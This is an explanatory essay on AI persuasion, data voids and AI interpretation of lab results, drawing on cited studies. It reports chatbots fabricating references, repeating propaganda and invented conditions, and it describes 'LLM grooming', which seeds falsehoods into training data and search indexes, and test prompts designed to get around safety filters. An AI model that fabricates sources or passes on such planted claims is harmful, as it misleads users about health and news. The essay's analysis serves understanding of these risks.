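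All of these participants were unsure, but not necessarily uninformed. One person might rate a theory about the Kennedy assassination at 50 after reading three books that disagree, and another after hearing half a podcast. Under the weighting rule, they have the same best guess but hold it with very different precision, and the second person is much more like the patient. The experiments didn't distinguish between these two kinds of people. The experiments also excluded everyone with a firm view, so they can't show whether unsure people moved further than committed ones.

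### Firm believers moved about as far

In the related paper *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory, with an average rating of about 81 out of 100. Belief fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another after an AI argued against the theory, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. The unsure people in the other study moved by 11 to 13 points when GPT-4o argued against their theories. This rough comparison suggests that firm believers were no harder to shift.

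The second experiment showed a similar pattern among its participants. The effect did not vary detectably with how strongly people believed at the start or how much they said they had already heard the other side. People who considered the theory important to their view of the world moved 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for others, but chance could explain that difference.

These results don't fit well with the idea that weak priors make people easy to persuade. The studies are only loosely comparable, however, because their AI models and participants differed, and someone who starts at 81 can drop further than someone who starts at 55. A firm belief may also rest on very little. A person who has heard the case for a theory for years, and almost nothing against it, may find an AI's evidence just as new as an undecided person would. If that explained the results, people who had heard many counterarguments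 should have moved less. They did not, though two survey questions are a crude measure of what someone has heard.

Removing facts and reasoned argument weakened the AI's persuasion much more than anything else the researchers removed. When told to persuade without them, the AI turned to stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The AI was as persuasive when its answers were half as long and when people were told in advance that it would try to change their minds, though the experiment could have missed modest losses. A single message kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The patient, who asks one question and reads four paragraphs of medical facts, therefore gets most of what made these conversations persuasive.

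### Knowledge and the lead over human persuaders

AI also differs from human persuaders in the amount of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. People in the UK rated a policy before and after a text chat with a partner, without being told whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than champion debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people.

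The AI's lead over human persuaders depended on how much people already knew about the issue. It was 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. (The paper labels the percentiles only for the preceding pair of figures, on initial attitudes, and evidently lists this pair in the same order.) This lead can grow while the AI's own effect shrinks, so the figures don't prove that AI persuades less informed people more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI moved less informed people by 13 points and humans moved them by 6, while the AI moved better informed people by 15 and humans moved them by 9.6. The leads would be 7.0 and 5.4, as reported, although the AI had persuaded the less informed group less.

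The finding suggests that replacing a human source with an AI makes more difference to people who know less. One possible reason is that the AI makes more claims. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A person who knows little about an issue presumably finds more of those 37 claims new, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that link.

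Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The persuasive claims in these experiments were therefore ones that looked factual to the reader. People could barely spot false claims even about policies that people in the UK could have heard of before, and a patient reading about liver enzymes for the first time is unlikely to do better.

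Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These people had months of ordinary news and conversation in the meantime, whereas the patient may hear nothing more about ALT until her next blood test.

### The ballot measure and the presidential race

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI moved opinion much further on a Massachusetts psychedelics ballot measure than on Harris and Trump. This contrast seems to show the effect of familiarity most clearly. The ballot-measure part involved about 500 people, according to Scientific American, and produced the largest shift in the project. Sceptics' support rose by nearly 15 points when the AI argued in favour, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

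Most voters already had a position on psychedelics policy, so their being easier to persuade doesn't show that they knew less about it. Connecticut Public's *Poll finds 4 of 5 ballot questions have strong support* (2024) describes an October 2024 survey in which 43% planned to vote yes, 43% planned to vote no, and 14% were unsure. Some of those positions may have been shallow, and the poll didn't measure how much people knew. Party loyalty could also explain why voters were easier to persuade, since opinion on the measure was less divided along party lines, according to PsyPost.

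The project's results from other countries make familiarity an even less certain explanation. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for a candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher after a chat with an AI supporting that candidate than after a chat with one supporting the opponent. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada's federal election and 6 to 9 in Poland's presidential election, both national contests. Voters there may have known less about the candidates than Americans knew about Trump, but weaker party loyalty could also explain the larger gaps, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

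In Canada, too, AI was more persuasive when it could use facts, at least for one candidate. The share intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a chat with an AI that was free to use facts, and by 2.5 points after a chat with one that avoided them. For his opponent, Mark Carney, avoiding facts made no detectable difference.

### What has been shown and what is inferred

Experiments clearly show that AI can move people who have little or no opinion, often by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale in one sitting. There is much weaker evidence that it moves them more than it moves people with stronger opinions. Wu and colleagues found this difference when everyone received the same AI responses, although their scale exaggerated it. The search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues gave mixed results. Among believers in conspiracy theories, the strength of the initial belief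 made no detectable difference to how far AI moved them. The experiments on the ballot measure and the invented city are consistent with a larger effect on people with little or no opinion, but they didn't test for one.

Researchers also measured people's certainty or knowledge in these comparisons rather than assigning it. People who know little about an issue may differ from those who know more in education, interest or trust in AI, and any of these could affect how far their opinions move. In the experiments on unsure people, for example, those who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less.

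A direct test would take a subject as unfamiliar as StormShield and teach a random half of the participants about it. Half of each group would then get a second source to consult during the chat. If the untaught participants changed their opinions more even when they had the second source, lack of knowledge would explain the difference. If the difference appeared only without that source, the lack of a competing source would matter more. The size of any difference would still need to be checked outside the survey, where Velez and colleagues found a much smaller effect.

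## Data voids: AI answers where reliable material is scarce

A second source protects a user only if a reliable one exists and she can find it. The patient with the red line is fairly lucky, because ALT is a routine test and many hospitals explain it online. Suppose instead that she asks whether a herbal sleep product, launched last spring, could have raised her ALT. The web may have only the maker's page, two shop pages that copy it, and a forum post. The assistant is then more likely to answer wrongly, and she is less likely to find a correction.

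### How voids open and who fills them

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up little or nothing, and developed the idea with Microsoft researcher danah boyd. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. So few people wrote about the town or searched for it that anyone could have got a new website onto the first page with modest effort. The first page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

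Nobody had set out to fill that void, but people sometimes compete to fill one. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that then appeared nowhere on the web. Search consultants posted the phrase all over the web, but the blogger Anil Dash won with a single post that he asked his readers to link to. His post was still the top result fifteen years later.

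*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), an expanded version of the earlier report, distinguishes five types of data void. Most of the examples below come from *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020), a fellowship project that tracked how voids develop.

| Type | How the void opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People suddenly search for a place or name that hardly anyone had written about | "Sutherland Springs", a Texas town where a gunman attacked a church in 2017 |
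| Strategic new terms | Manipulators publish pages around a phrase, then push it into the news | "Crisis actors", for shooting victims who were supposedly pretending |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term that people still search for | "Social justice warriors" |
| Fragmented concepts | Different words for one subject lead to different sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
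| Problematic queries | A disturbing question keeps returning bad results until someone publishes good material | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

The Sutherland Springs attack shows that a data void can be filled both deliberately and by accident. Within hours of the attack, people with a political agenda used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing label "Antifa". They knew that search engines promote posts from those sites when little else is available. A Newsweek journalist then tried to expose the rumour in an article whose headline attributed it to far-right media. Search results cut the headline short, so readers saw only the claim that Antifa was responsible for the murders, and the article helped to spread the rumour.

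Breaking-news voids usually close once newsrooms publish enough, but sometimes only after searches have died down. EC and colleagues found that major outlets addressed the rumour of a rigged 2020 Iowa caucus as searches surged, or slightly earlier. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or days after searches had died down, although a local newspaper was faster.

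Other voids last for years because few people search for the term and nobody hurries to correct the results. Golebiewski and boyd consider most voids harmless until something sends many people searching at once, which is reasonable when the concern is mass manipulation. But a wrong answer to an obscure question can mislead one patient without any surge in searches, and newsrooms have no reason to correct an error that affects so few people.

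### Searching to check a false story

People who doubt a claim are often advised to look it up. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with Americans. The researchers selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, most of them only two or three days old. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Participants judged the same articles with or without encouragement to search online first.

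| Experiment | Design | Judgments of false articles | Rise in share calling a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random groups, with and without a prompt to search | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in 2, three to six months after publication | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in 2, popular Covid-19 articles in June 2020 | 772 | 6.7 points |
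| 5 | Random groups, one required to search Google | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, the rise was about a fifth of the starting level, which implies an increase from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The third experiment used the same articles as the second months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and the effect was about as large.

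Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, by 7.2 and 15 points. In the three experiments that questioned the same people twice, belief in false articles rose more. Searching therefore seems to make people more likely to believe both true and false articles, and the experiments don't show that it leaves people worse informed overall.

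For the fifth experiment, the researchers asked participants to install a browser plug-in that recorded their top ten Google results. Belief in false articles rose clearly among participants when at least a tenth of their links led to unreliable news sites. It did not rise among those who saw only very reliable sites. These two groups made about 42% of the searchers' judgments, but splitting all the searchers by the average quality of their results gave a similar pattern. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause, because participants' own search terms partly determined what they saw. Very reliable results also did not reduce belief in the false articles, perhaps because good outlets had covered the general subject without addressing the particular claim.

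Participants who pasted a false article's headline or web address into their search got at least one unreliable link 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" alone returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that added "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had written about famine, but the phrase "engineered famine" came from people promoting the story.

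However, only about 9% of queries used the headline or address. Multiplying the figures shows that pasted queries that returned an unreliable link made up about 7% of all queries, while other queries that returned one made up about 19%. Teaching people not to paste headlines would therefore not prevent most of the exposure to unreliable links.

### How an assistant answers when it has little to go on

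An AI assistant draws on two sources, and both can have little material on a topic. One is its training data, a very large body of text from which the language model learns by predicting the next word. Facts that occur thousands of times in that text reliably shape the model's predictions, but a fact that occurs twice may have almost no effect, and one that first appeared after training ended has none.

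The model can still produce an answer, because it has learned what answers to similar questions look like. Asked about the herbal product, it might list nausea, drowsiness and a mild rise in liver enzymes, since lists of side effects often contain those items. Some of the list may be right. If the patient asks for evidence, the model can likewise combine a plausible author, journal and year into a reference to a paper that may not exist. Fabrication is a particular risk with minor historical figures, small companies and rare diseases, because few documents exist from which the model could learn the facts.

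Many assistants therefore search the web before they answer, and the pages they find are the other store of information. This helps with recent events and obscure facts if someone reliable has written about them. When nobody has, the search returns whatever exists. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), in which boyd looks back on the original work, notes that search engines of the time never reported a lack of information, because their designers had built them to return something.

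An assistant can also miss reliable pages that do exist. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, the AI Overviews that Google places above them, and the chatbot Gemini on 11,500 queries. Ordinary search was significantly more likely to retrieve government, educational and popular websites. AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google had access to their content. A university hospital that blocked the crawler could have the best page on a rare liver condition, and a user who read only the AI Overview might never learn of it.

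The assistant then turns the pages into prose, which can hide how few pages it found. Someone who searched for Harrold-Oklaunion could see from the weather forecasts and property listings that there was little to find, but an assistant's four clear paragraphs about the herbal product look much like four about aspirin. Researchers who tested eight AI search tools on news articles complained that conversational answers often conceal serious problems with the underlying information (quoted in Fortune, 2025). CJR, the journalism review that published the test, reports that the failures included invented links and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Those tools are now well over a year old, so the test is better evidence that such errors occur than of how common they are now.

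Repetition makes the problem worse. Low-quality outlets often reuse one another's stories, as Aslett and colleagues note, and shops copy product descriptions. Suppose three pages repeat one claim, and the patient treats them as three independent reports, each with a precision of 1. If her prior precision was 0.1, her belief would have a precision of 3.1 instead of the 1.1 that a single report justifies. When her doctor later gives her a figure with a precision of 1, she would give it about 24% of the weight instead of 48%. An assistant that summarises the three pages as "several sources" makes this mistake more likely, because she can't see that they share an origin.

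Assistants sometimes point out weak evidence. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Where the warning appears also matters. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a French magazine that had never published it, and added only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

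Chatbots seem to refuse outright less often than they used to. The Decoder describes audits in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked leading chatbots about known false claims. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later. A refusal leaves a user who has no other source with nothing, but a chatbot that never refuses needs another way to tell the user that the evidence is poor.

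### An eye condition that does not exist

Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, shows how far false information can spread when reliable material is scarce. Two fake preprints, papers posted online before peer review, introduced the condition in 2024, and chatbots then described it to users as real. A journal article also cited the fake work. The journal later retracted the article, but the preprints stayed online until April 2026.

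An invented disease creates an almost complete data void. Ophthalmologists write about conditions they treat, so before the hoax became known, none had a reason to write that bixonimania doesn't exist. The only documents that used the word described it as a real condition and were formatted as research. An unfamiliar diagnosis might have made an eye doctor suspicious, but a patient with sore eyes would expect not to recognize the name of her condition.

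The case shows that a false medical claim can pass from two preprints into chatbot answers and a published article. It doesn't show how often this happens. People would rarely have asked about the condition unless they had already seen the name or a chatbot had suggested it, and similar hoaxes that fooled no chatbot would have attracted less attention. The case also doesn't show that AI is worse than search, because anyone who searched for the word could have found the same preprints. The citation in the published article shows that people who write for journals can also make this mistake.

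Removing the preprints only partly solves the problem, because a model trained while they were online may still have learned from them, and other pages may have copied them. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad material does not fix a void unless someone replaces it with good material, because new bad material can easily appear. Articles about the hoax can fill the void for bixonimania, but most errors on obscure subjects never attract such articles.

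A marketing experiment produced a similar result with a company instead of a disease. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, tested eight AI systems on an invented brand called Xarumei. Almost all of them used fabricated details from third-party sites, even though the brand's official FAQ denied those details. The experimenter concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false". Roger Montti, a critic at Search Engine Journal, replied that the experiment never really tested truth against lies. The objection is reasonable, because an invented company has no real history for its official page to describe accurately. But the experiment still shows how readily AI systems used detailed claims when they had little other material.

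### AI compared with ordinary search

These faults matter less if the patient's alternative is worse. In *From Search Engines to Answer Engines*, the group behind the search experiments later had people evaluate recent news stories with either Google or Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes an answer. Kylan Rutherford, one of the researchers, reports in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth* that in data voids, Perplexity still increased belief in misinformation, but much less than Google did. Among people who used Perplexity effectively, the increase was close to zero.

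Rutherford mentions that many participants who used Perplexity also checked Google, and felt able to go ahead when the two agreed. The researchers at first regarded this as cheating. Some of Perplexity's advantage might therefore come from consulting two sources. Effective users may also have been more careful to begin with, so their better results don't show that a careless user could do as well with the same tool.

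In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared answers rather than readers' beliefs. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the falsehood, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

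The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they failed to challenge a falsehood less often than ordinary search links did. This comparison may understate the chatbots' practical advantage, because NPR counted a first page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page could pass because of one good link in ninth place, which most users would never have opened.

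AI summaries on search pages did worse than the chatbots and left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The difference between chatbots and summaries affects many people, because Google alone accounted for 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). People can get an AI answer from a search page without choosing to consult an AI.

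Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair for estimating how often an average user encounters a falsehood, but the test was deliberately about rare questions. A more serious limitation is that NewsGuard had already identified and checked all 15 stories. A claim about a little-known supplement may never be identified or checked, so the chatbots' success rate could be lower on such claims.

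Search companies used to be more cautious in data voids. Rutherford says that Google had a policy of leaving out AI summaries where reliable material was scarce or the topic was linked to misinformation, though the policy was changing. Little of that caution seems to remain, since AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions in NPR's test. Rutherford sees such caution as a missed opportunity, because AI could help most with these questions. He attributes it to fear of blame, since an AI summary, unlike a list of links, contains claims of its own. That fear has some basis, as a Munich court recently held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

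False information may also be more convincing when it comes from an AI than from other sources. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* presented the same health texts in different formats. Readers found false texts more credible as a conversation with a language model than as an online article, although they still rated true information above false information overall. Discussion forums had a similar advantage, so the conversational format may matter more than the AI. If an assistant is wrong half as often as the search results it replaces, it leaves fewer people with false beliefs unless they accept its errors more than twice as often as they accept errors in search results. The study did not measure how often people accept errors, and nobody has yet shown a difference that large in a data void.

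The speed of AI search could help or hurt users. In two experiments, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that people using AI search finished faster and made fewer, more complex queries than people using ordinary search. Making fewer queries lowers the chance of running into a bad page, but also of finding the one page that contradicts the answer. Users who stop at the first reply also miss the benefit of asking the tool to check its answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, now prefers to start with AI tools on subjects outside his expertise, and he told NPR that asking the tool to look again at the evidence and sources usually improves the answer.

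### Do Russian sites seed chatbots or fill gaps?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard said the network was using a tactic called LLM grooming, which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter the training data of language models or the search indexes that chatbots consult.

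Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counting claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation together with claims they endorsed. For their own test, they used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, and five matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They gave each of four chatbots every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

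Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the disinformation. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make the matter seem unsettled to a reader who had never heard of the network.

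The strongest evidence for the void explanation is which prompts led to these citations. NewsGuard's specific prompts produced 14 of the 34, prompts matched to narrow Pravda stories produced the other 20, and prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none. If Pravda material had contaminated the models broadly, it should have appeared in answers on familiar subjects too. The percentages are less informative, because 13 prompts cannot represent what people ask, and a different mix could easily have raised or lowered the 5%.

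Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who fill voids on purpose, and NewsGuard's definition of grooming includes placing material where a chatbot's search tool will find it. A story about a fictitious laboratory has no reliable coverage because Pravda made the story up. A chatbot's citation of Pravda on that story fits both explanations, and we can't tell from it whether the publishers were targeting chatbots, search engines or human readers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create voids artificially. Their results are evidence against widespread contamination, but publishers may still have intended to cause it.

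They also argue that ordinary users will seldom encounter such answers, because the user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. This is reassuring about the public as a whole, but less so about someone who has just read one of the stories, because she is likely to ask about its particular names and places, which would meet the first two conditions.

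Later evidence supports the view that a scarcity of reliable material matters, whoever causes it. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search links did. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Publishing reliable material therefore helps against both propaganda networks and accidental gaps, while blocking known propaganda sites helps only against the networks.

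NewsGuard's later audit shows how much these figures depend on the test. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found in August 2025 that Perplexity spread false information in 46.67% of cases, whereas Rutherford and his colleagues found that Perplexity raised false belief less than Google did. Both results can be right, because NewsGuard chose known falsehoods and had no ordinary search engine for comparison. A tool could therefore do badly in its audit and still be the better choice for someone checking a news story.

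### Local elections and languages other than English

A question can have very few sources without being a data void. The early voting hours in a small county may appear on only one website, but that is enough if the site belongs to the election office. This may be why chatbots did well on States United's questions about voting procedure but often made mistakes in The Washington Post's test of voter guides, since no public office publishes an authoritative account of what every school board candidate thinks. Questions about procedure become riskier when the procedure changes. If a polling place moves a week before the election, the assistant may find plenty of material, but it will include one new notice and years of pages that give the old address.

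Reliable material can be scarce in some languages even on large subjects. Golebiewski and boyd expected data voids to be a greater problem outside English, where search engines have less material to draw on. Cheap AI-written pages can fill some of these voids, and The Decoder reports that NewsGuard had counted 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages. The tests by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so the chatbots' fairly good results may not hold in other languages. *Misinformation Exposure in the Chinese Web* addresses part of this gap with 12,161 yes-or-no questions drawn from Chinese search logs. Search engines, chatbots and AI overviews differed substantially in how accurately they answered.

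A language can also have plenty of material but little independent reporting when a government controls the media. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked AI models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A user who reads only Chinese would have trouble noticing the difference, because the Chinese web pages she might check come from the same controlled media.

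AI can also carry information across the language barrier. Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only rebuttal was in Turkish. An AI tool found the rebuttal and summarised it in reply to his question. A search in English would probably have turned up only the conspiracy theories. Someone who doesn't read Turkish still cannot judge the rebuttal for herself, but she at least learns that it exists.

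## Reading lab results with an AI assistant

A patient who sees her ALT result of 68 shown in red can find plenty about ALT from hospitals and charities, so she is not in a data void. But what the 68 means depends on facts about her that no web page contains, and she is reading it before anyone who knows those facts has looked at it.

### Why patients see results first

American hospitals often used to hold back sensitive results until a clinician had reviewed them. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, for example, the length of the delay depended on how sensitive and complex the test was, according to *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*. Vanderbilt dropped the delays in January 2021, shortly before a federal rule against "information blocking" took effect on 5 April. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*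 explains that the US health department indicated that a general policy of delaying results would probably break the rule, even if the clinician had not yet seen them. Many organisations therefore post results to the patient's online account immediately.

In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 people at four academic medical centres, 96% preferred to get results immediately even if their clinician hadn't reviewed them. Some respondents worried more after seeing an abnormal result. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a study of 249 practitioners who order tests, in which 83.8% reported more calls from patients once delays in releasing results ended.

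Many people now ask an AI about such results. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Over the previous year, 32% had asked an AI about their physical or mental health, and 19% had asked one to explain a medical test, lab result or diagnosis. Of the people who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they got test results before they could talk to a provider. Over the same year, 80% of adults got health information from a professional and 68% from a search engine, so the assistant is seldom anyone's only source for long, though it may be the only one when the result first arrives.

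OpenAI's figures are much larger because they cover the whole world. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that seven in ten American health conversations took place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. If clinics close at weekends, 123 of the week's 168 hours (73%) fall outside those times, so the figure doesn't show a surge of late-night questions. People seem to ask at all hours, and mostly when the clinic can't answer.

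### What a red line means

A reference range that covers the middle 95% of healthy people leaves out the other 5%, so each test has a 5% chance of flagging a healthy person. Blood work usually includes many tests. If 20 tests were independent, the chance that a healthy person would get at least one flag would be

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Tests on a real panel are not independent. ALT and AST, another liver enzyme, tend to rise together, and two of the standard measures of red blood cells nearly duplicate each other. As a result, usually fewer than 64% of healthy people get at least one flag, but those who get one are more likely to get several. Healthy people still average one flag each (20 tests times 5%), however much the tests overlap.

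A flag also doesn't give the chance that a person has a disease. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive in 90% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 95% (it is negative in 95% of people without it). Among 10,000 people, the results would look like this.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
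| Do not have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people with a positive result, only 90 are ill, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.15.$$

Many people would guess closer to 90%, because they overlook how rare the disease is. So many more people are healthy than ill that a 5% error rate among the healthy produces most of the positive results. If an assistant tells a worried user "this test is 90% sensitive", the statement is true, but she is likely to misread it.

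This arithmetic is also why doctors often repeat a test. If all 585 people took it again and the errors in the second round were unrelated to those in the first, 81 ill people and about 25 healthy ones would test positive again. The chance of disease among people who tested positive twice would rise to about 77%. But errors often recur. For example, someone whose ALT rose after a hard run may go running before the second test too.

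ALT is harder to interpret than this example because it can rise for many reasons, each with its own probability. A value just above the range is weaker evidence for any of them than a value ten times higher.

### What the printout leaves out

The 1% in the example is a person's chance of having the disease, given everything known about her before the test. If her symptoms and history put her in a group in which 20% have the disease, an identical printout with the same positive result means an 82% chance of disease instead of 15%.

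The missing facts about the patient include how she feels, what medicines and supplements she takes, how much she drinks, whether she exercised hard that week, and why her doctor ordered the test. Earlier values matter too. An ALT of 68 suggests a stable condition if it was 66 in each of the past three years, but a change if it was 20 in the spring. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* lists the need for symptoms and medical history among the reasons AI was slower to reach laboratory medicine than fields such as radiology, where it can work from an image.

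Her doctor has much of this information on file. The assistant has only what she types, unless it asks for more or she has given it access to her records. Since July 2026, American users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records so that the assistant can compare a new result with earlier ones, which could fill one of the largest gaps in what it knows about her. OpenAI warns that the records may be out of date, for instance by listing a medicine the user has stopped taking, and advises people to check important details against the original source.

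### Tests of the assistant alone

The same review of laboratory medicine describes an early test in which Munoz-Zuluaga and colleagues put 65 laboratory questions to ChatGPT, which answered 50.7% correctly and another 23.1% partly. Models have improved a great deal since, and researchers now test them on harder material. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) gave 100 written cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two blinded experts scored each answer for diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety, for a total between 4 and 24. An answer could get the lowest mark for safety and still score 19, so a good average doesn't necessarily mean that dangerous answers are rare.

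*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real blood counts from first-visit patients, all of whom had blood conditions. This sample can show whether a model misses disease, but not how often it would alarm a healthy person who has one out-of-range result.

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, came much closer to the patient's question. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it how urgently people in 30 medical scenarios needed care. They wrote each scenario with and without measurements such as lab values, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex in 16 ways, for a total of 960 answers. Prompts with measurements included the line "These results just posted to my patient portal." Three physicians had judged how urgent each case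 was. Half of the scenarios had a single right answer, and the table shows the tool's results on those.

| Right advice | Scenarios | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

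One scenario, mildly raised liver enzymes in a person without symptoms, closely matches the red line. The right advice was to see a doctor within a few weeks, and ChatGPT Health gave it in 31 of 32 answers. The remaining answer advised monitoring at home. For a low platelet count on routine blood work, which also calls for a visit within weeks, 7 of 32 answers advised monitoring at home. The 32 answers in each case came from variations on a single story, so they provide little evidence about other patterns of liver or platelet results.

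Lab values and other measurements helped the tool a great deal in mild cases. When the right advice was to stay at home, the tool gave it in 66% of answers with measurements and 5% without. But measurements can also mislead. In an emergency scenario involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the tool recognised the urgency in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone but missed it in 5 of the 16 that included measurements. In some of those answers, it described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring, although other values on the same list showed the emergency.

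### How much the wording of a test matters

The finding that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies, which the American Academy of Family Physicians repeated in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. That figure comes from two scenarios. The tool underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It missed none of the 128 emergencies that were more obvious, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

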